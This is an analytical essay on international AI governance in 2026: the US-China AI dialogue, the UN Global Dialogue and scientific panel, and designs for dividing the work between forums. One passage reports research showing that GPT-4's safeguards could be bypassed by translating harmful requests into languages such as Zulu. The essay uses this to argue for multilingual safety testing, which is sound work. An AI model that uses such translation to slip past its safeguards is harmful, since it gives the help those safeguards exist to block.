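"Risks and benefits" could cover almost anything, including jobs, medicine and censorship. Bessent's description is much narrower. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he listed best practices for testing advanced models before release, human judgement over the technology, and direct alerts about serious incidents. Of these, China's public summary listed only the channel for incident alerts.

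China instead sees the dialogue as a supplement to a wide agenda that belongs in another forum. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

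Washington takes almost the opposite view. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Stan's report, he also rejects any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump likewise opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

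The two positions are compatible for now, because both allow a small bilateral dialogue. They would conflict if the dialogue produced something useful. Suppose American and Chinese experts agreed on a good test for whether an AI model can copy itself without permission. China would have a strong reason to take the test to the UN as an example for others to follow, and Kratsios would see this as the drift he had warned about.

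In a June 2026 speech, Bessent called a Chinese lead the biggest AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of the same speech, adds that he ranked this risk above worries about safety or job losses. He also claimed that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead. If he meant it, he has a reason to discuss safety only in ways that preserve the US lead.

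### Sharing methods or trading limits

American analysts agree that the talks should be narrow but disagree about what they should produce. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts, with no concessions on either side. Their initial list has three risks: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps someone make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models would stay off the agenda.

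Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further, seeking agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis-management system in which the governments set red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for governments that distrust each other.

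They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls "parallel" discussions and actions. Each country would adopt safety measures because it saw the benefit for itself, without waiting for the other to do the same. This avoids hard bargaining and the need for the two sides to inspect each other, but it works only for measures that are worth taking alone.

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. Testing a model for cyber misuse mainly protects the country that does it. Delaying a dangerous model's release protects both countries equally, but the drawbacks fall only on the country that delays.

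| Measure | Benefit | Cost to the country acting | Its result if it acts alone | Result for each if both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for misuse | 4 to the country acting | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Delaying a release | 3 to both countries | 4 | −1 | +2 |

Each country would test its models whatever the other did, so parallel action is enough for testing. Neither would delay a release alone. Both would be better off if both delayed, but each would do even better by releasing its own model while the other waited, because it would get a benefit of 3 and give up nothing. A delay therefore needs the kind of bargain McGuire has in mind and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to it.

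MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the governments have built some trust. Events have moved a little faster than they expected when they wrote in July 2026. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, which is at least the beginning of Triolo's crisis mechanism. In November, Bessent announced what amounts to a red line on autonomous military action. But in both cases the governments agreed only on the general subject and left the specifics for later, so the caution about what they could negotiate in detail still looks justified.

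The choice of delegates also remains a problem. MacCarthy and Schonander asked both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts to avoid a repeat of Geneva. Bessent has ample authority, but he also runs the economic talks with China, so his counterparts are unlikely to set tariffs aside when the subject changes to AI.

### What two studies found

Two papers from 2025 looked for topics that the US and China could usefully discuss. In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages. They coded the documents with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive that classifies AI governance texts by subject, then looked for overlap in the risks described and the ways of governing AI recommended.

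The strong and moderate overlaps included algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the involvement of many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety. These fit a narrow agenda slightly awkwardly, because transparency and reliability bear on both catastrophic risk and societal harm. A system that nobody can explain might wrongly refuse someone a loan or give a false warning of a missile attack. The documents suggest that the easiest common ground may be technical issues that aren't especially tied to catastrophic risk. MacCarthy and Schonander's list partly reflects this, since it includes unreliable systems, but only those that could wreck critical infrastructure.

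But common vocabulary is weak evidence of a common interest. Both governments can recommend "transparency" while one wants companies to explain themselves to customers and the other to a regulator. Documents also leave out what a government would rather not publish, including much of its thinking on cyberattacks and weapons.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem more directly. It examines why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past and uses US-China cooperation on AI as a case study. It then assesses areas of safety research by the risk that joint work could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other.

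They concluded that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system, for example that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size, ideally without revealing anything else about the system. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer follows after an incident. Neither requires a country to hand over its best model.

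By this standard, the incident channel is a sensible place to start because it is mostly procedural. Exchanging methods for testing advanced models is riskier, because a rival could learn from detailed results how capable a model is. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

Neither government has mentioned verification in its public descriptions of the dialogue. They don't need it while they only exchange methods, but they would need it for any limit on what they build. Researchers could start working on verification now, years before the governments have anything to verify, and this may be the most useful practical suggestion in either paper.

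### Can the talks survive the rivalry?

The dialogue has continued despite two disputes. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American companies' terms of use restrict it. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The first session of the AI dialogue still went ahead later in September.

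Distillation is difficult to keep out of safety talks. Washington sees it mainly as a way for Chinese companies to catch up cheaply. But a company that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards, so distillation could also spread dangerous abilities. Triolo's red lines include the theft of models, but MacCarthy and Schonander's short list does not.

The second dispute was about chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. They cover overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not import. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Xi met Trump anyway, and Bessent insisted the next day that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

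This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the two governments have separated AI safety from their rivalry. China had other reasons to keep the meeting. The two countries were discussing tariff cuts on about $60 billion of trade, and their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI talks may have survived because they were attached to trade talks that neither side wanted to lose. If so, the AI talks could fail if the trade talks do.

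China has cut off talks on shared dangers before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking with the United States and cancelled several military talks. In July 2024, it suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan. It suspended the climate and nuclear talks even though climate change and nuclear war threaten China as much as anyone, and Taiwan was on neither agenda.

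| Talks | Suspended | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Leaders agreed to resume them in November 2022 |
| Arms control | July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Leaders made the statement on nuclear weapons and AI in November 2024, outside these talks |

The climate talks resumed after about 100 days, and the pause made little difference to a problem that builds up over decades. An incident channel would be of little use if it stopped working during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

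The arms control case is more hopeful. Only four months after suspending the talks, China joined the United States in saying that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A one-off statement doesn't depend on officials continuing to meet, and the same may be true of the understanding on military AI, if both governments ever publish it. Regular exchanges between experts are much easier to interrupt.

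China has also told the United States, in effect, that the dialogue depends on the rest of the relationship. Guo called it integral to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that Beijing wants. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the sentence on AI immediately precedes a warning to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. Both earlier suspensions began over Taiwan. Keeping Taiwan and chips off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, would help the experts concentrate, but Xi could still call off the talks.

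Two design choices could make suspension of the incident channel less likely. The governments could run it from technical offices in both countries, where staff could answer without a minister's permission. They could also agree in advance to keep it open if they suspended other talks. China could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly, at a time when it might need a warning itself.

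### What the talks leave out

Bessent's agenda includes none of the usual societal harms. Job losses, discrimination, surveillance and disinformation could fit under "risks and benefits", but neither government has publicly proposed discussing them in the dialogue. Both may be content to leave them out. The Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and controls political speech, and the Trump administration opposes most new AI regulation at home.

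In October 2026, the China Economic Net commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) welcomed the US-China dialogue and described a world troubled by disinformation, leaks of personal data, entrenched algorithmic discrimination and malicious use. It suggested that the two countries discuss limits on how people apply AI, secure and controllable systems, protection against malicious use and the handling of sudden dangers. Only malicious use is clearly on both lists. The commentary is not official policy, but it suggests that a writer with a wide view of AI risk can still expect narrow talks, even though the word *anquan* would allow wider ones.

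The narrow scope also leaves out parts of catastrophic risk. If the governments followed MacCarthy and Schonander's advice, they could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure but not whether to restrict them. They also would not discuss giving Chinese institutions access to the best American models for defence, an idea Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in the United States. Yet Mythos prompted the talks because it found flaws in software, and some of the same software runs in Chinese hospitals and banks. The agenda would therefore cover AI-assisted cyberattacks but not access to one of the strongest defences against them.

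The dialogue includes only the United States and China, though its results would affect many other countries. The June incident involved an American company and an Australian government service, and the published texts would not require Washington or Beijing to warn Australia about a similar one. The new chip rule applies to data centres in third countries, but their governments have no say in the dialogue, which keeps export controls off its agenda. Someone in any country could download a Chinese or American model and misuse it.

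China presents itself as the defender of these countries. On 16 November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to a report edited by 汪. A dialogue between the two leading AI powers is also fairly exclusive. Excluding others is easier to justify when the two governments only warn each other about accidents than when they decide which abilities are too dangerous to release. If the talks led to the limits that McGuire wants, companies in Europe, India or South Korea could catch up, so both Washington and Beijing would want those countries to accept the limits as well.

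## How the work can be divided between forums

Some AI problems need an agreement between two governments, some need nearly every government, and many need only one. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, a 2024 paper from the Oxford Martin School, offers a way to tell them apart. It gives four reasons for governments to act together:

- One country's choices affect people in other countries (cross-border externalities).
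- Companies can escape a rule by moving to a country without it (regulatory arbitrage).
- Some governments lack the staff, money or skills to govern the technology alone.
- National rules and technical systems work better when they are compatible (interoperability).

All four reasons apply to a model that helps someone make a pathogen. An outbreak would cross borders. A developer facing strict tests in one country could release its model from another, and a customer turned away by one DNA supplier could try another abroad. Few governments employ people who can test what a model knows about dangerous biology. Those that do can use one another's results only if they agree on what counts as a failed test.

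The case for international talks on biased hiring software is weaker. The employer and the rejected applicant usually live in the same country, so little of the harm crosses a border. A foreign vendor gains little by moving, because a government can regulate every employer that uses the software on its territory. A better reason to cooperate is that a small labour ministry may have nobody who can audit the software. Compatible rules would also help, though mostly by reducing the vendor's paperwork.

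The Oxford paper applies its four factors to nine policy areas. It finds strong benefits from international work on overseeing companies that rent out computing power, tracing the origin of online content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risks. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips and the reduction of bias. These two groups only loosely match the division between catastrophic risks and societal harms. The first includes tracing the origin of content, which is mainly a defence against disinformation and fraud, and the second includes the distribution of chips, which helps determine who can build the most dangerous models.

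Tests of this kind also undervalue rights. Racial discrimination in one country rarely injures people in another, but in 1965 governments adopted a UN convention against it because they thought it unacceptable anywhere. And even if an issue passes all four tests, it may be unclear how many governments should deal with it, or whether they should do so in the same meeting as other issues.

### One forum for everything

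The UN Global Dialogue comes closest to a single forum for AI. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and six heads of state or government, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Companies, universities and campaigners attended alongside 163 country delegations.

The Dialogue's agenda comes mainly from an August 2025 General Assembly resolution, which lists seven areas for discussion. The organisers grouped these into four themes and collected 1,532 written submissions about priorities. After the meeting, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in their own name. The UN says the Dialogue is deliberately "not a negotiating forum", because formal negotiation would make it harder for countries to take part as equals. Governments and organisations also presented more than 350 voluntary initiatives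 and commitments, and Guterres announced a pledge on child safety.

Because the Dialogue has no joint text to adopt, one unacceptable clause can't block a whole agreement, but no participant has to give anything up either. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, complain that the Dialogue has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms it discussed. They want it to move on to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines for those harms. That is reasonable, but the participating governments would have to negotiate the rules, and the organisers designed the Dialogue to avoid such negotiations.

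Even this forum's mandate excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The boundary between military and civilian uses is hard to apply to cyberattacks, because an army and a criminal gang can use the same model to find the same flaw.

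Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was also largely missing from the Dialogue. Many of the governments present practise it, which is a likelier explanation than the mandate. Police surveillance isn't a military use, and human rights were one of the four themes, so the mandate didn't rule the subject out.

### What the submissions asked for

Civil society groups sent the largest share of the written submissions, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because so many submissions came from Asia and Africa, the interest in safety is hard to dismiss as a preoccupation of rich countries.

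This doesn't show support for putting catastrophic risk first, though. The submission form, reproduced in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four of the resolution's seven areas. One was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and none referred to catastrophic risk. Someone worried about engineered pandemics and someone worried about a chatbot's advice to teenagers would have ticked the same box. The Forum, a civil society coalition, put safety first on its own list and cited growing evidence of AI harms in general.

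Respondents could also choose both safety and capacity-building, so the governments' ranking doesn't show that they would give up one for the other. For some governments, the two are hard to separate. According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Aneja told the meeting that the lack of capacity for *oversight* was among the least discussed AI divides. A government that asks for help with testing foreign models is asking for capacity-building that it would use for safety.

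### How much room severe risks received

In his speech at the opening, published by the United Nations, Guterres put safety first among four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify risks. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, he put red lines second, ahead of capacity and transparency.

The programme gave these ideas less prominence. The United Nations website shows that the organisers combined two of the resolution's areas, safe AI and the compatibility of national approaches, in one of the four themes. Compatibility then dominated the opening of the safety session. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a facilitator compared national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with an adapter. In the opening speeches, only Rebecca Finlay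 of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and researchers, explicitly mentioned the most severe risks. She said that these risks, and risks to vulnerable groups such as children, required precautionary action on the advice of independent experts.

Compatible terms and reporting matter for both catastrophic risks and societal harms. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister and Finlay's co-chair, wanted governments to work on shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys explained why shared terms aren't enough. Infosys had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found that "transparency" in an international technical standard meant a model that people can explain, while in the EU's AI Act it meant logs and other evidence. A government that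 receives a warning about a "serious" incident could likewise understand the word differently from the sender.

Time was also short. The moderator of the first panel allowed each speaker three minutes per answer. If all 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes in the safety session, they would have needed more than eight hours, but the session lasted less than three hours. Up to two thematic discussions ran at the same time, which is hard on small delegations.

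The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, in which they saw convergence on four points: AI's promise for development, persistent divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these points, none of which mentions weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the protection of children stood out among the recurring themes.

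The four points cover subjects on which the co-chairs thought governments were close to agreeing, so a subject could be missing because delegations disagreed about it or because they hardly discussed it. Either way, someone who relied on the Dialogue alone to reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would have seen little progress in the first year.

### The demand for a seat and the American refusal

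Developing countries have a strong argument about fairness. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN AI Advisory Body, looked at a sample of international AI initiatives outside the UN and estimated that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions. Seven countries, the members of the G7, belonged to every initiative in the sample. The 118 countries will still have to live with foreign models and with standards that others wrote.

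There is also a safety argument. Bogantes Zamora told the session in Geneva that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because whoever has the computing power influences which risks people measure and in which languages. Models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found they could often get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. A test that a few rich countries designed in English could miss a route to catastrophic misuse that a Zulu-speaking tester would try first.

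During the General Assembly in September 2026, several governments linked their support for safety to a larger role for themselves. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to slow development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention. Pakistan's position is the most relevant to a narrow agenda because it suggests that some poorer countries would accept limits on advanced AI if the limits did not protect the companies already in the lead.

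The United States rejects the UN's role. It let the resolution of August 2025 pass by consensus, but a month later Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Aneja and Gupta describe the American absence from the Dialogue as an important political signal, since many smaller governments adjust their positions to Washington's.

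The UN's new Dialogue can't adopt binding text, so it is poorly suited to the central control that the United States objects to. PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reported that Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, called the new UN bodies the most inclusive approach to governing AI but "mostly powerless" in practice. A more plausible worry is that the Dialogue's language could later be copied into national laws, technical standards or a treaty. This sometimes happens with UN texts, and the Dialogue's supporters hope it will happen here.

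### Two tracks in one summit

A summit host can limit the agenda to advanced AI, cover AI in general, or run the two side by side. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford memo, Velasco and Trager (2025) proposed separate tracks, one for advanced AI and its gravest risks and the other for broader questions such as access, jobs and the public interest. The memo's contributors included a researcher at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies.

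Countries with advanced developers and testing institutes would do most of the work in the first track, while the second would be open to everyone. The host and other governments would decide together which track each issue belonged in, and each track would produce its own text. The leaders could still meet at the end and present both texts.

Separate tracks would let testers confer with each other, and these meetings could take place several times a year without waiting for ministers. Separate tracks would also help keep severe risk on the agenda when the host has other interests, as a separate chapter did in Seoul. They have a political advantage too, because the United States might attend talks on testing advanced models while avoiding a debate about global rules.

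Most countries would end up in the less powerful track. If the track on catastrophic risks agreed on which models were too dangerous to release, its decisions would affect every country that hoped to use them, while the track on societal harms might produce only another general statement on digital skills. Governments that have complained for years about being left out would quickly notice this difference in power.

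The G20 offers a partial model. It has a finance track for finance ministers and central banks, and a second track for most other subjects. The finance track is often more powerful, but every member takes part in both. In AI talks, too, the unfairness comes from dividing the members, so a host could avoid it by dividing only the agenda. However, letting more than a hundred delegations into the technical track would slow it down. A compromise might give each region a few seats, pay for the experts who fill them, and let every government comment on the results before they become final.

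Some issues are hard to assign to a single track. At the UN Dialogue, the organisers placed open AI models under the theme of AI divides, next to capacity-building, because a free model helps a university in Dakar that can't afford a commercial one. A summit's safety track could discuss the same model as a tool whose safeguards anyone can remove. One track might then encourage developers to publish their models' weights while the other advised against it. The host would need a joint session for issues like this, and the most contested ones would probably end up there.

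### Separate bodies with separate jobs

Governments already work through many bodies, each with its own membership and purpose. The network of government testing institutes has the most technical expertise. In 2025, its members jointly tested models in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili, to see how well safeguards and testing methods carried over from English. This work needs engineers and language specialists more than diplomats, and it produces methods that other countries can copy.

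The network's scope depends on decisions by its member governments. When a government tells its institute to stop working on bias, as Britain did, the network is less able to study bias, even if other members care about it. Neither China nor India was among the ten founders. Members can therefore share findings on American models fairly easily, but they have no regular way to exchange findings with the Chinese institutions that know most about Chinese models.

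The G7 is faster and more political. Tanner and colleagues describe how the heads of leading AI companies joined national leaders at Évian in June 2026, which would be hard to arrange at a UN meeting of 193 states. Seven governments can also agree on a text in months. The G7's Hiroshima process, named after its 2023 summit, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. At the UN session on safety, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan and partners in Southeast Asia, especially Singapore, were comparing the Hiroshima framework with the region's own. He said they had found many more similarities than gaps, and that most of the gaps came from social and cultural differences. A small group's rules can evidently spread, but countries that adopt them later have less say over their content.

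China's prime minister, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China has presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI more widely. The organisation is too new to judge by results. It might give poorer countries training, models and computing power that the G7 has not offered. But no Western country has signed up so far, so it could also split the work between a group that includes China and discusses access, and a group that includes the United States and tests models.

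Unofficial talks between experts can cross that divide more easily. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines on self-copying systems, power-seeking, deception, cyberattacks and help with developing weapons. The organisers could keep the agenda this narrow because they chose the guests and nobody needed instructions from a government.

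Another group used the UN meeting in Geneva to present a report on extreme AI risks. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch with the International Federation of the Red Cross and others, says the room was full. According to the report, governments and scientists across jurisdictions use different words for these risks, such as "existential", "frontier" or "catastrophic", but their concerns overlap considerably. That overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants official talks. However, the launch was a side event to the Dialogue, and its hosts could not commit any government.

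Experts' ideas sometimes reach negotiators. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of an unofficial series on nuclear dangers, suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still failed to agree on underground tests, so the precedent is only moderately encouraging.

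Separate bodies can move quickly because each has fewer members and subjects, and because a dispute in one doesn't automatically stop the others. But nobody is responsible for the whole. Governments and companies can also take an issue to whichever body is likely to give them the answer they want, a practice known as forum shopping. A country that disliked strict testing could sign a weaker text elsewhere and claim to be cooperating.

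### Shared science, separate negotiations

Governments could instead divide the negotiations but share the evidence. The UN created its scientific panel partly for this purpose. The panel reports once a year and, like the Dialogue, leaves out military uses. Its 40 members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair it, under a rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

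The preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed the members. By comparison, the UN's climate panel took about eight years to complete its latest round of assessments, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel is faster partly because its scientists don't need that approval. However, a government that never approved a finding can disown it more easily, and the United States opposed the panel from the start.

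The report covers both catastrophic risks and societal harms. This breadth causes few problems in a scientific report, because including a chapter on employment doesn't require anyone to give up the chapter on biological weapons. Negotiators can use the chapters they need. A ministry of labour could use one part and a group of testing institutes another, and both would be working from the same definitions and sources.

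The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for sharing science between separate negotiations. In 2005, at the request of the members of both the climate and ozone agreements, scientists from the two bodies published a joint report on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that were warming the climate. The report made the problem clear without merging the negotiations, but the protocol's members did not agree to reduce the substitutes until 2016.

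IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* observes that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national interests. Companies also hold much of the evidence, and outside scientists can't repeat experiments on an unreleased model the way they can take their own air samples. The paper, based on a 2024 meeting of experts, recommended two assessments. The UN would lead a broad one that closely involved its member states, and independent scientists would write a narrower yearly report on advanced AI.

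The *International AI Safety Report* now leaves topics such as bias and privacy to the UN panel and others. This handover is better than Britain's before the Bletchley summit, because every country has a seat at the UN. Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, which should help the two coordinate but makes their reports less useful as independent checks on each other.

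### Comparing the four designs

The table gives a judgement of each design, based on how its nearest real example has worked so far.

| Design | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Chance that a harm falls between forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forum for everything | Slow; one session a year and no joint text | High, though the United States stays away | Wide, but with little time for detail | Low on paper; military uses are outside |
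| Two tracks in one summit | Moderate; depends on the host | Depends on who may join the technical track | High in the technical track | Moderate, mainly for issues that fit both tracks |
| Separate bodies | Often fast | High among members, low among others | High | High if nobody compares their agendas |
| Shared science, separate negotiations | Fast reports, negotiations at their own pace | Fairly high for the science | High, but limited by company secrecy | Lower, if scientists identify the gaps |

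In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international bodies to compare one central organisation with several separate ones. They argued that a central organisation would save states from duplicating work and, if strong, could stand up to them. But it might be too slow to keep up with the technology and too brittle to survive a serious dispute. They thought a well-designed organisation with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

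The first year of the Dialogue supports the worry about speed more than the hope of power. The Center on International Cooperation points out that universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. For the pathogen, a delay of several years could be very harmful, and most of the early work concerns the few countries that build advanced models or supply DNA, so separate bodies or a technical track suit that work better. For biased hiring software, speed matters less than whether the people affected have a voice, and most of the binding rules will be national. A universal forum can help labour ministries learn from one another without a treaty.

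Several separate bodies can miss fewer harms than a single forum, so the usual objection that harms will go unaddressed if the work is divided is only half right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of three bodies has a 60% chance of taking up a given harm. If they choose independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. A single forum with an 80% chance of taking it up would miss it 20% of the time.

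But the forums do not choose their subjects independently, because many of the same governments sit in them. If all three tended to avoid the same subjects, the chance of a gap could approach 40%. Domestic surveillance is a real example, largely missing from both the US-China talks and the UN Dialogue. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is binding, but governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, a common justification for surveillance. Adding a fourth or fifth forum with the same members wouldn't help much.

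Catastrophic risks can be left without a forum too. The UN Dialogue and the panel's work exclude military uses, and the civilian institutes that test models have limited knowledge of how armed forces use them. A loss of control that began in a military network could therefore surprise most of the people responsible for watching for one.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could help address the gaps without negotiating anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, use the panel's work to structure the meeting. They could go through the harms in the panel's report, ask which body deals with each one and which countries belong to it, and publish the resulting list, including the gaps. The panel could not examine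 military uses, but the co-chairs could record that the subject belongs elsewhere. Publishing the gaps would not oblige any government to fill them, but it would make it harder for governments to claim that someone else had already done so.
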